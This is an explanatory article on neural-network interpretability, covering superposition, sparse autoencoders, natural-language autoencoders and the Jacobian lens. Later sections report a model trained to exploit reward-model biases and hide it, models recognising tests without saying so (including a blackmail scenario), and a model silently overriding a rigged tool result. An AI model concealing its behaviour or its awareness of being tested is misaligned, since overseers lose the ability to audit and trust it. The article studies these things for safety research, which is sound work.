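A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. One can prove this by drawing directions at random and bounding the chance that any two lie too close. This standard argument guarantees room for at least *e* to the power *n*ε²/4 directions, where ε is the largest overlap allowed between any two (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). With 10,000 dimensions and an overlap of at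 most 0.1, which keeps every pair between 84 and 96 degrees apart, the formula guarantees about 70 billion directions. With 1,000 dimensions it guarantees only twelve, far fewer than the thousand perpendicular ones, so it is useful only for large spaces.

A network can't use anything like 70 billion features at once, because small overlaps add up. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.01. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their combined effect on the reading of another feature is typically about 0.1, which is small enough to ignore. If 2,500 are active, the effect is about 0.5, which makes it hard to distinguish whether the other feature is present. The number of features active at once therefore matters more than the total number available.

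The width a layer needs also depends on how the network reads the features back. Shi and colleagues report that if one fixed linear map has to recover every possible combination of active features, the width must grow almost with the square of the number active. If the network could instead search for the smallest set of features that would explain the vector, the width would need to grow only roughly in proportion to that number. But such a search takes many steps, and a network's next layer can apply only one multiplication and one simple function. For certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute every task also needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

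### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, because when a network has more features than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, so finding them doesn't prove that a network uses it. In the rotated cat and dog example, two neurons represent two features whose directions are at right angles, yet both neurons respond to both animals.

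*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that researchers and funders often conflate the two ideas. Besides rotated features, it lists two other ways for neurons to become polysemantic. A network might represent a feature by something other than a direction, as when an activation of 1 means one thing and an activation of 2 in the same neuron means another. Or it might represent its inputs by a combined code that has no separate features. The post also quotes a glossary that makes the same distinction, written by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind.

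Chance can also put two features on one neuron, even when there are neurons to spare. Training starts from random weights, so a neuron may respond slightly to two unrelated features from the beginning. Victor Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), showed that training can then strengthen both responses instead of separating them. As a rough illustration, if 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of landing together. About five pairs will therefore share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons have no feature at all.

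To establish superposition, one has to look at the features' directions, not the neurons. Shi and colleagues count features as in superposition if their directions overlap and a single reader of a specified kind can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. This definition is hard to apply to a real network because nobody knows in advance what its features are.

The best-studied layers of InceptionV1 contain neurons that detect curves at particular orientations, but some orientations are missing. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) ran sparse autoencoders on these layers and found directions for additional curves that filled some of the gaps. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into features with a single meaning. We would expect superposition to produce curve detectors that have no neuron of their own, but a rotation of the features relative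 to the neurons could also hide them. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that neurons are an incomplete list of features than that the layer has more features than neurons.

### Cammarata's second look at the neurons

Nick Cammarata, who helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat and car neuron famous, now argues that he and others misread the evidence. He makes the case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 on the website of his employer, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), Cammarata describes looking again at the images that activate the neuron and asking, for a few seconds, what single thing it might be detecting. He concluded that it was a V shape, visible in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car.

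People can usually find something in common among any set of images after seeing them. Dean W. Ball, in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), explains Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, among other things, and suggests that they are all made in Italy. Before accepting such an explanation for a real neuron, one would want to check that the neuron responds to other Italian products but not to the same goods from elsewhere.

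The V shape has at least some support of this kind. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) adds that pool tables activate it, while a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't. These are Cammarata's own observations, but they go well beyond cats and cars. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), an aggregator's summary, mentions his 30 October revision clarifying that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their shared feature.

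Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. A neuron begins by detecting one pattern and then adds others, each related to an earlier one. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some web addresses in Base64 (an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits) and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again. He attributes other cases to poor tools, the poor explanations people wrote with them, and networks that learned badly. He also lists superposition as a possibility, but no longer thinks it explains the early examples.

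He backs this with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. A neuron in such a model can take positive or negative values, and a "neuron pole" seems to be one of these two signs. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, that another 7% have two related functions, and that 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

Counting by poles makes the figure harder to interpret. In the triangle of features A, B and C, the first neuron is positive for A and negative for both B and C, while the second is positive for B and negative for C. Three of the four poles have exactly one meaning, even though the network is a standard example of superposition, so a high share of single-meaning poles can't rule superposition out. Cammarata's stronger argument is that if superposition were the cause, the meanings that share a neuron should be unrelated,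 but he keeps finding that they are related.

A second result concerns GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of them in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error on the new figure is about four percentage points either way. But the earlier project used a different test, scoring each written explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Mowshowitz similarly warns against reading the essay as reporting a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

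Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thought that Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. He also doubted that reading neurons one at a time could ever give a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

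This objection holds even if all of Cammarata's descriptions are right. InceptionV1 has to distinguish cats from cars, and a neuron for V shapes can't do that alone, so the network must combine it with others, perhaps ones for fur or metal. The V-shape neuron would have a single meaning, but "cat" would still be a pattern across many neurons. Cammarata has moved away from expecting one noun per neuron. He now thinks of neurons as gates that let some signals through and block others, and says that asking for a neuron's single meaning is "almost the wrong question".

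His essay presents a working hypothesis, and Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that a technical paper on the language-model experiments is still to come. Until other researchers can apply his criteria to neurons he didn't choose, the 90% is best taken as his own estimate. But the cat and car neuron no longer looks like good evidence that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily.

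### Networks trained to be readable

Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by training networks whose neurons are readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all of a model's weights to be zero. Each neuron has only a few connections as a result, which makes it harder for the neuron to help represent many unrelated concepts.

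They tested the result on small tasks, such as closing a string in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't require. What remained was often small enough to understand. In the quotation task, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished double from single.

At a given size, models with sparser weights were less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team could not keep them readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number by current standards. They also estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

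Oskin changed what the units compute, not the number of connections. In his transformer, each unit in the feed-forward layers (the parts that process each word's vector separately) combines two detectors, A and B, whose values must lie between 0 and 1. One kind of unit computes A × B, which can be read as "A and B". The other computes A × (1 − B), or "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the first gives 0.18 and the second 0.72. He applies a similar method to the vectors that the model moves from one word to another.

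A detector whose value stays near 0.5 is not much use to a reader, so Oskin added a training penalty of *v*(1 − *v*) on each detector's value *v*. The penalty is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. When it was too strong, it ruined the model. A detector that is 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest incurs no penalty, but neither does one that is always 0. If a detector's average value is μ, its average penalty is μ(1 − μ) minus its variance, which comes to zero in both cases. Training tended towards detectors stuck at 0, so Oskin required every detector's value to vary by at least a minimum amount.

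By his measure, 78% of the model's feed-forward detectors and 50% of the values that pass between words are decisive and respond to context. The measure was also part of the training objective, so a high score is weaker evidence of readability than it would be for an ordinary network. He had less success naming the detectors. Most respond selectively, but only about half affect the output in a way that matches a recognisable category of words. Features tied to particular words are represented by single units, while abstract ones remain spread over many, increasingly so in deeper layers.

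Oskin reports that the model predicts text as well as a conventional one, which would make it much more efficient than weight-sparse training. He also reduced the spreading of concepts across units by penalising units that are active at the same time. One concept that had occupied 562 units then moved to a single unit, again with no loss of quality. But units that are never active together can't share building blocks. Oskin expects this to make the model worse at combining concepts in ways not found in its training data, but he has not yet measured how much worse.

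## Recovering learned features and describing them in words

If a layer stores its features as overlapping directions, researchers can't list them by reading neurons one at a time, but they can try to recover the directions and then describe each in words. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the hidden vectors of the first. Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of work on sparse coding, which breaks a signal into a few parts drawn from a large set.

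### How a sparse autoencoder works

In McCoy and colleagues' example, the vectors (2.0, −0.3) for "dogs" and (0.6, 1.8) for "jump" add up to (2.6, 1.5) for "dogs jump". A sparse autoencoder has to reverse that addition. It receives only millions of sums and must find a dictionary of parts and which parts each sum contains.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a version with two layers. The encoder computes one number for each dictionary entry, using the same weighted sum and ReLU as an ordinary neuron:

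*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *x* is the hidden vector, *e*ᵢ is a list of weights for entry *i*, and *b*ᵢ is a constant. Because of the ReLU, most entries can be exactly zero on a given input. The decoder holds a direction *d*ᵢ for each entry. It multiplies every direction by its number and adds up the results, together with a constant vector *c*:

*x*′ = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts both layers to make the following loss small:

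loss = ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the hidden vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active entry and is scaled by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the entries small and the directions long.

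A dictionary with more entries than the vector has dimensions could rebuild the vector in countless ways, most of which would use nearly every entry. The penalty favours dictionaries that need only a few entries. Suppose a dictionary has entries for "dogs" and "jump", each with a direction of length 1. It can rebuild the vector for "dogs jump" exactly with the first at strength 2.02 and the second at 1.90. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2.02 + 1.90), or about 0.39.

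At this stage an entry is only a numbered direction. To label it, researchers run a large amount of text through both networks, collect the passages that activate the entry most strongly, and look for what they have in common. No team can do this by hand for millions of entries, so a language model usually reads the passages and writes the description. To check the description, a model given only that description predicts how strongly the entry will respond to each word of new passages, and the label's score depends on how well the predictions match the actual responses. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus rate the fit between a description and a passage from 0, for irrelevant, to 3, for a clean match.

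Researchers usually call dictionary entries "features", but they may not be the features the network itself uses, so "entry" is the safer word.

### Thirty-four million entries for one model

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on hidden vectors from the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token (a word or piece of a word).

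One entry in the largest dictionary responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the team trained the dictionary only on text. Other entries respond to neuroscience, to tourist attractions, or to tunnels and other transport infrastructure where traffic gets stuck. Many respond to the same concept in several languages, and some respond to both examples and discussions of a concept, such as insecure code and prose about insecure code. The team also found entries for deception and the pursuit of power, but warned against reading much into them, since a model that represents the concept of lying does not necessarily lie.

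These examples are hand-picked, and the dictionaries had large gaps. Their reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance in the hidden vectors. Many entries were also dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Dead entries made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one, but it therefore had only four times as many working entries, about 12 million.

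Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the team found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. In general, the rarer a concept was in the training text, the larger the dictionary had to be to include it.

The percentage of variance explained doesn't measure how much the missing part matters. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this more directly in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They built a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4 and substituted its reconstructions for the original vectors as the model ran. The missing part mattered enough that GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

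### One correct dictionary or several

An incomplete dictionary could still list some of the network's own features correctly, but only if a correct dictionary exists, and the loss gives a reason to doubt that one does.

Suppose the dictionary gains a third entry that points straight at "dogs jump". That entry alone can rebuild the vector at strength 3.00, for a penalty of 0.30 instead of 0.39. Because a straight line to a point is shorter than a route with a bend, the penalty always favours giving a common combination its own entry if there is room. A small dictionary has no room, so its entries must be reusable parts. Which entries appear therefore depends on the dictionary size and λ that the researcher picked, as well as on the network.

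Feature splitting shows this effect. Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in an existing dictionary. It split an entry for Einstein into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people.

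One can defend feature splitting by comparing it to zooming in on a map. A map of California and a street plan of San Francisco are both correct, and there is no need to decide which one shows the real units of geography. This defense is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that there is a single right list of features.

It also doesn't cover absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Because "short" starts with S, a dictionary with an entry for "short" and another for words starting with S would normally activate both on that word, and training penalizes each activation. If the direction for "short" tilts to include the initial letter, the general entry can stay at zero, which lowers the penalty. Chanin and colleagues found an entry that looked like a detector for words starting with S but failed to respond to "short". If a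 general entry for deception behaved the same way, someone using it to detect deception could miss the kinds common enough to have their own entries.

Bart Bussmann and colleagues reduced absorption in 2025 with Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which train a series of nested dictionaries. Each dictionary has to rebuild the vector without help from the larger ones, so a general entry in a small dictionary can't omit cases that only a specialized entry in a larger one would cover. Reconstruction gets slightly worse. The method helps because its designers built in a bias toward general concepts, so its success isn't independent evidence that the network has the same bias.

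Even if one correct dictionary exists, training may not find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, and changed only the random numbers that training started from. Dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared only about 30% of them. Autoencoders with ReLU and the penalty above were more consistent than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries and sets the rest to zero.

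In a 2025 paper, Xiangchen Song and colleagues replied, in effect, that this is an engineering problem. They matched the entries of separately trained dictionaries and reached an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical, even with the newer type. Paulo and Belrose counted entries with a close partner, while Song and colleagues averaged over all pairs, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. An average of 0.80 leaves room for many poor matches. Agreement between dictionaries would also not show that their entries are correct, because two dictionaries can share a mistake that the penalty encourages.

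Researchers can test whether a dictionary is correct only when they know the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Anton Korznikov and colleagues, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. Artificial data may be harder than real data, or hard in different ways, but the gap means that good reconstruction alone is poor evidence that a dictionary is correct.

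### Labels, random networks and probes

A label can be accurate even if the entry it describes is only one of several possible choices. The usual scores mostly measure whether the described concept is present when the entry is active. An absorbed entry can score well, since every word that activates the S detector does start with S. Noticing the problem requires looking for words that should activate the detector but don't. Labels based on the strongest activations can also miss what an entry does at weaker ones. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of an older model and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates.

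Thomas Heap and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), applied sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers with random weights. Although these networks had learned nothing, the autoencoders extracted features that scored about as highly in automated labelling as those from trained models.

This can happen even when the labels are correct. A random network still turns the words "bridge" and "giraffe" into different vectors, so it does contain a direction that responds to bridges. That structure comes from the text, so a high score can't show that the network learned a concept, let alone that it uses one. Entries that track something absent from the individual words, such as sarcasm, are better evidence of learning.

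Shi and colleagues cite another control from Korznikov and colleagues, who used a trained language model but kept the dictionary's directions close to their random starting points. On several standard tests, these dictionaries came close to fully trained ones. The random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normally trained dictionaries. On a test in which researchers changed the model's output by editing entries, the random baselines scored 0.73 and the trained dictionaries 0.72. These results seem more likely to mean that the tests are too easy than that trained dictionaries are worthless.

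The editing result also weakens the usual argument that entries matter to behaviour, which is that strengthening an entry often changes a model's output in the way its label suggests. Such a change shows that the direction influences the output, but many directions do, including some that no one would call a feature of the network. Tracing what contributed to one particular output gives more specific evidence. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rigged a code-running tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An analysis using dictionary entries found an "ends in 91" entry active while the model was still reading the sum. When the model wrote its answer, this entry outweighed an "ends in 92" entry from the tool's result.

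Researchers can detect a concept they already have in mind more simply with a probe, a single weighted sum trained on labelled examples to tell whether a hidden vector contains a given property. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that use dictionary entries with ordinary probes across 113 datasets. They included conditions that should favour dictionaries, such as very little data or wrong labels. The dictionary probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found similar results when trying to detect harmful requests, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025.

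In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues accept these results but argue that they measure the wrong thing. To build a probe for harmful requests, someone has to think of harmful requests first and collect examples, whereas a dictionary can reveal concepts nobody was looking for. This seems to be the strongest argument for the method. It holds even if the dictionary's entries aren't the network's own features, because a researcher can treat each entry as a suggestion and check it by other means.

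### Turning a whole vector into text

A few hundred entries are active on every token, so a reader who wants an explanation has to look up many labels and guess how they fit together. Anthropic acknowledged in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the output of such tools is complex and needs interpreting. Its new method, published in May 2026, replaces the dictionary with ordinary prose.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models besides the one under study. Both start as copies of it. Training repeats the following steps:

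1. The program takes a hidden vector from a middle or late layer of the model under study.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with this vector in place of one of the words, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces a vector.
4. The program measures the squared distance between the two vectors. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and it makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of description that led to a small one.

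The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average vector, and 1 if it rebuilds every vector exactly.

This procedure doesn't require the description to make sense. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. So the team first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage. This brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training, with a penalty on changes in the verbalizer's wording, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

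The descriptions can suggest explanations that nobody would otherwise have thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and well before the model wrote any Russian. The team then suspected that the training data contained examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples.

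The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the main training took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Each vector also needs its own description of several hundred words, so describing every token is impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### How the descriptions performed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around information that a hidden vector probably contained, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they tried. Some gains were small. For example, scores for the Opus 4.6 descriptions on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. Because the tests compare stages of training, they do not show that the method is better than others. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests.

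They also wanted to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested without saying so in its text. They took fifty tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the fifty descriptions mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were flagged. In seven of those ten, the model's text never mentioned a test. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests. When the team rewrote test questions to sound like real requests, the share of flagged responses fell or stayed about the same.

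The measure also misses cases in which the model recognises a test. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote openly about being in a test more often than the descriptions mentioned one. The fifty sampled tokens covered only a small part of the long responses, and even descriptions of tokens right beside such a remark failed to mention it. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how often the model recognises a test.

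In the auditing experiment, the target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a deliberate flaw. Researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to cater to 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the reason for the model's odd behaviour.

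Agents that could talk to the model and read its descriptions were able to find the reason without any training data. A typical agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then came across a description with a phrase like "known reward model biases". Dictionary entries did not reliably help. There was an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the separate habits. The descriptions also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the model's training data. Those agents looked mainly at the later stages of training, although the documents about the invented study were in the first. Agents that could search only the first stage did not benefit from the descriptions, since searching for "reward model" was enough. The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

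The team built this verbalizer from a copy of the flawed model, so its own weights already contained the invented study. A description that names the study may therefore come from those weights as well as from the vector. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the flaw, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the vector itself contained the idea.

### Whether good reconstruction makes a description true

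The reconstructor's only input is the description, so if it can rebuild most of the vector, the description must carry most of the vector's information. This is the argument for trusting the descriptions, but a description can carry that information without being true.

False descriptions can still allow perfect reconstruction. For example, the verbalizer could output "Monday" for vectors that represent Tuesday, and vice versa, while the reconstructor learned to swap them back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such private codes by changing the descriptions before reconstruction. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French made little difference, so the information doesn't depend on odd wording. Paraphrasing would not expose the swapped weekdays, though a translation might. The best protection against such a swap is probably that both models start with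 the ordinary meanings of words, and there is no obvious reason for training to exchange them.

Ordinary falsehoods are a bigger problem. The descriptions included checkable statements about the text the model had been reading, and many were false. The share of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. For a passage on Korean history, one description falsely stated that the passage mentioned *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations. Statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be right.

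To see why such errors persist, the team deleted single statements and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting a true statement hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false statement related to the passage hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle presumably brings the rebuilt vector closer to the original than naming none, so training does little to remove the error. The differences were also too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

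Statements about the model's own processing, such as that it suspects a test, cannot be checked against any text, so the team tried to change the processing that such statements describe. A system prompt rewarded Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. The team edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's hidden vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This is better evidence than reconstruction because the edit changed the reason stated in the descriptions, not the answer. However, it comes from one artificial prompt, and the original behaviour was so sensitive to small details that the team apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public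 service.

Good reconstruction is therefore evidence that a description is accurate as a whole. It does not establish that any single sentence in the description is true, and auditors usually want to rely on individual sentences.

### What a model can put into words itself

A verbalizer describes another model's vectors from outside. In July 2026, a different Anthropic team published a study of what a model can report from within. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, begin by asking how a small change to a hidden vector would affect the words that the model goes on to produce. Written as a formula, the effect is

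*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

The fraction is the rate at which each entry of the final layer's vector, at the same position in the text or a later one, changes when an entry of the earlier vector changes. This rate differs from prompt to prompt, so the team averaged it over a thousand prompts to get *J*. Multiplying a hidden vector by *J*, and then by the table the model uses to score possible next words, gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model say. The team calls this method the Jacobian lens. It assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary, and the J-space consists of the vectors that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

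The lens often shows words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" shows up in its middle layers. Replacing the spider component with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

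This part of the vector never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the hidden vectors beyond what random directions would explain. To find out what the rest does, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's vector for a concept into a component inside the J-space, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped in another sport's J-space component, that sport was among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials. When they instead swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size, this happened on only 5% of trials.

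The remainder still matters for other tasks. Given a passage in Spanish, the model normally names the language correctly and gives "Hola" as the word for hello. After the team swapped the Spanish component for the French one, it answered "French" and "Bonjour". Yet it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and could still notice a French sentence that they had inserted. The model evidently represents the language in more than one way, and only one of them affects what it says about the language.

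Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position had similarly uneven effects. Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a review was positive, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero. Its accuracy fell much less on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps.

What a model can report can depend on the task. A model that continues a text with fixed line lengths has to track the number of characters, but no number appears in the lens as it writes. If a user asks how long the line is, numbers do appear, and changing them changes the answer. So the count was available in the model all along but entered the J-space only when the task required it. Content outside the J-space at a given moment may be impossible for the model to report, or it may become reportable when a question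 requires it.

The workspace seems to hold few ideas at once. About 25 directions are active at a time, but several often belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were detectable at a time. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list of 80 was detectable after the first few, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues suggest in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the number of separate contents is therefore lower than 25. They also note that the activations are "spiky", with a few strong values and many near zero, as one would expect if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols, a parallel they think is worth exploring.

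The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it misses some content that takes several tokens to name. Swaps also worked poorly for number words, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them inside it in a form the lens doesn't match.

The two Anthropic studies give very different figures for how much of a hidden vector can be put into words. Descriptions of a few hundred words let a reconstructor recover 60 to 80% of the variance, while the J-space holds less than 10%. The studies used different models and measures, but the gap probably also arises because an outside observer can describe information that the model can use without being ready to mention it. Grammar, genre and the position in a line are examples, and describing them helps to rebuild the vector. Most of the dictionary entries that Gurnee and colleagues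 found outside the J-space were of this sort, dominated by syntax and bookkeeping.

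## Learned concepts for which people have no word

A researcher could isolate a feature as a direction that responds to only one property and still have no name for it. For example, one feature in the past-tense network that Smolensky discusses is "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". It applies to a sound made with rounded lips that comes after a sound made at the front of the mouth and before one made at the back. A linguist can easily check whether a word contains such a sequence, but English has no word for it, and speakers don't think in terms of it.

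Features that people choose for a neural network come with descriptions. According to Smolensky, designers usually borrowed the input and output features from existing theories of the subject and adapted them. Features that arise in hidden layers during training come with no description. Describing one may take a paragraph or require an idea that nobody has had yet.

### The argument for new words

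Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for such concepts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and machines divide the world into different concepts.
2. Understanding and controlling a machine is a problem of communication, because people have to refer to its concepts and convey their own.
3. Existing words don't cover the machine's concepts.
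4. New words can, if they are neither too specific nor too general.

Hewitt and colleagues assume the first premise and illustrate it with the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol surprised expert players. AlphaGo went on to win the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move depended on a general pattern that people had not thought of and still don't understand. They expect machine concepts to differ from human ones even where a human word seems to fit. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give the concept its own label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways not yet discovered.

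The paper's third premise claims less than its title does. The paper concedes that existing words may be able to describe any concept, if the description can be long enough. But someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". The obstacle is therefore mostly the length of the description, since people can't easily combine or pass on a concept that takes a page to mention.

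On the fourth premise, a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys little. Even a well-chosen word refers to a concept without explaining it. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that a learner can, with help, acquire what is just beyond their current ability. They expect successful new words to stand for concepts in that range.

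### Training a new word

To teach a language model a word, Hewitt and colleagues add a row to its table of embeddings and freeze everything else. They use the word in otherwise ordinary prompts and pair each prompt with a response that shows the intended concept. The simplest loss for this is

loss = average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*)

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the wanted response, *e* is the new word's embedding, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that response. Training adjusts only *e*. In practice they use a loss that also compares the wanted response with an unwanted one. Since the rest of the model stays the same, prompts without the new word work exactly as before.

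In their first experiment, they asked Google's Gemma for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. When the prompt told Gemma in English to "ensure" this length, none of its answers to the test questions complied. When a trained word replaced "ensure", many more answers had the right length.

A second word stood for variety. For the training data, a stronger model read up to four earlier answers to a question and wrote a different one. Hewitt and colleagues then had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was about 20% even after a hundred tries. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chance rose sharply.

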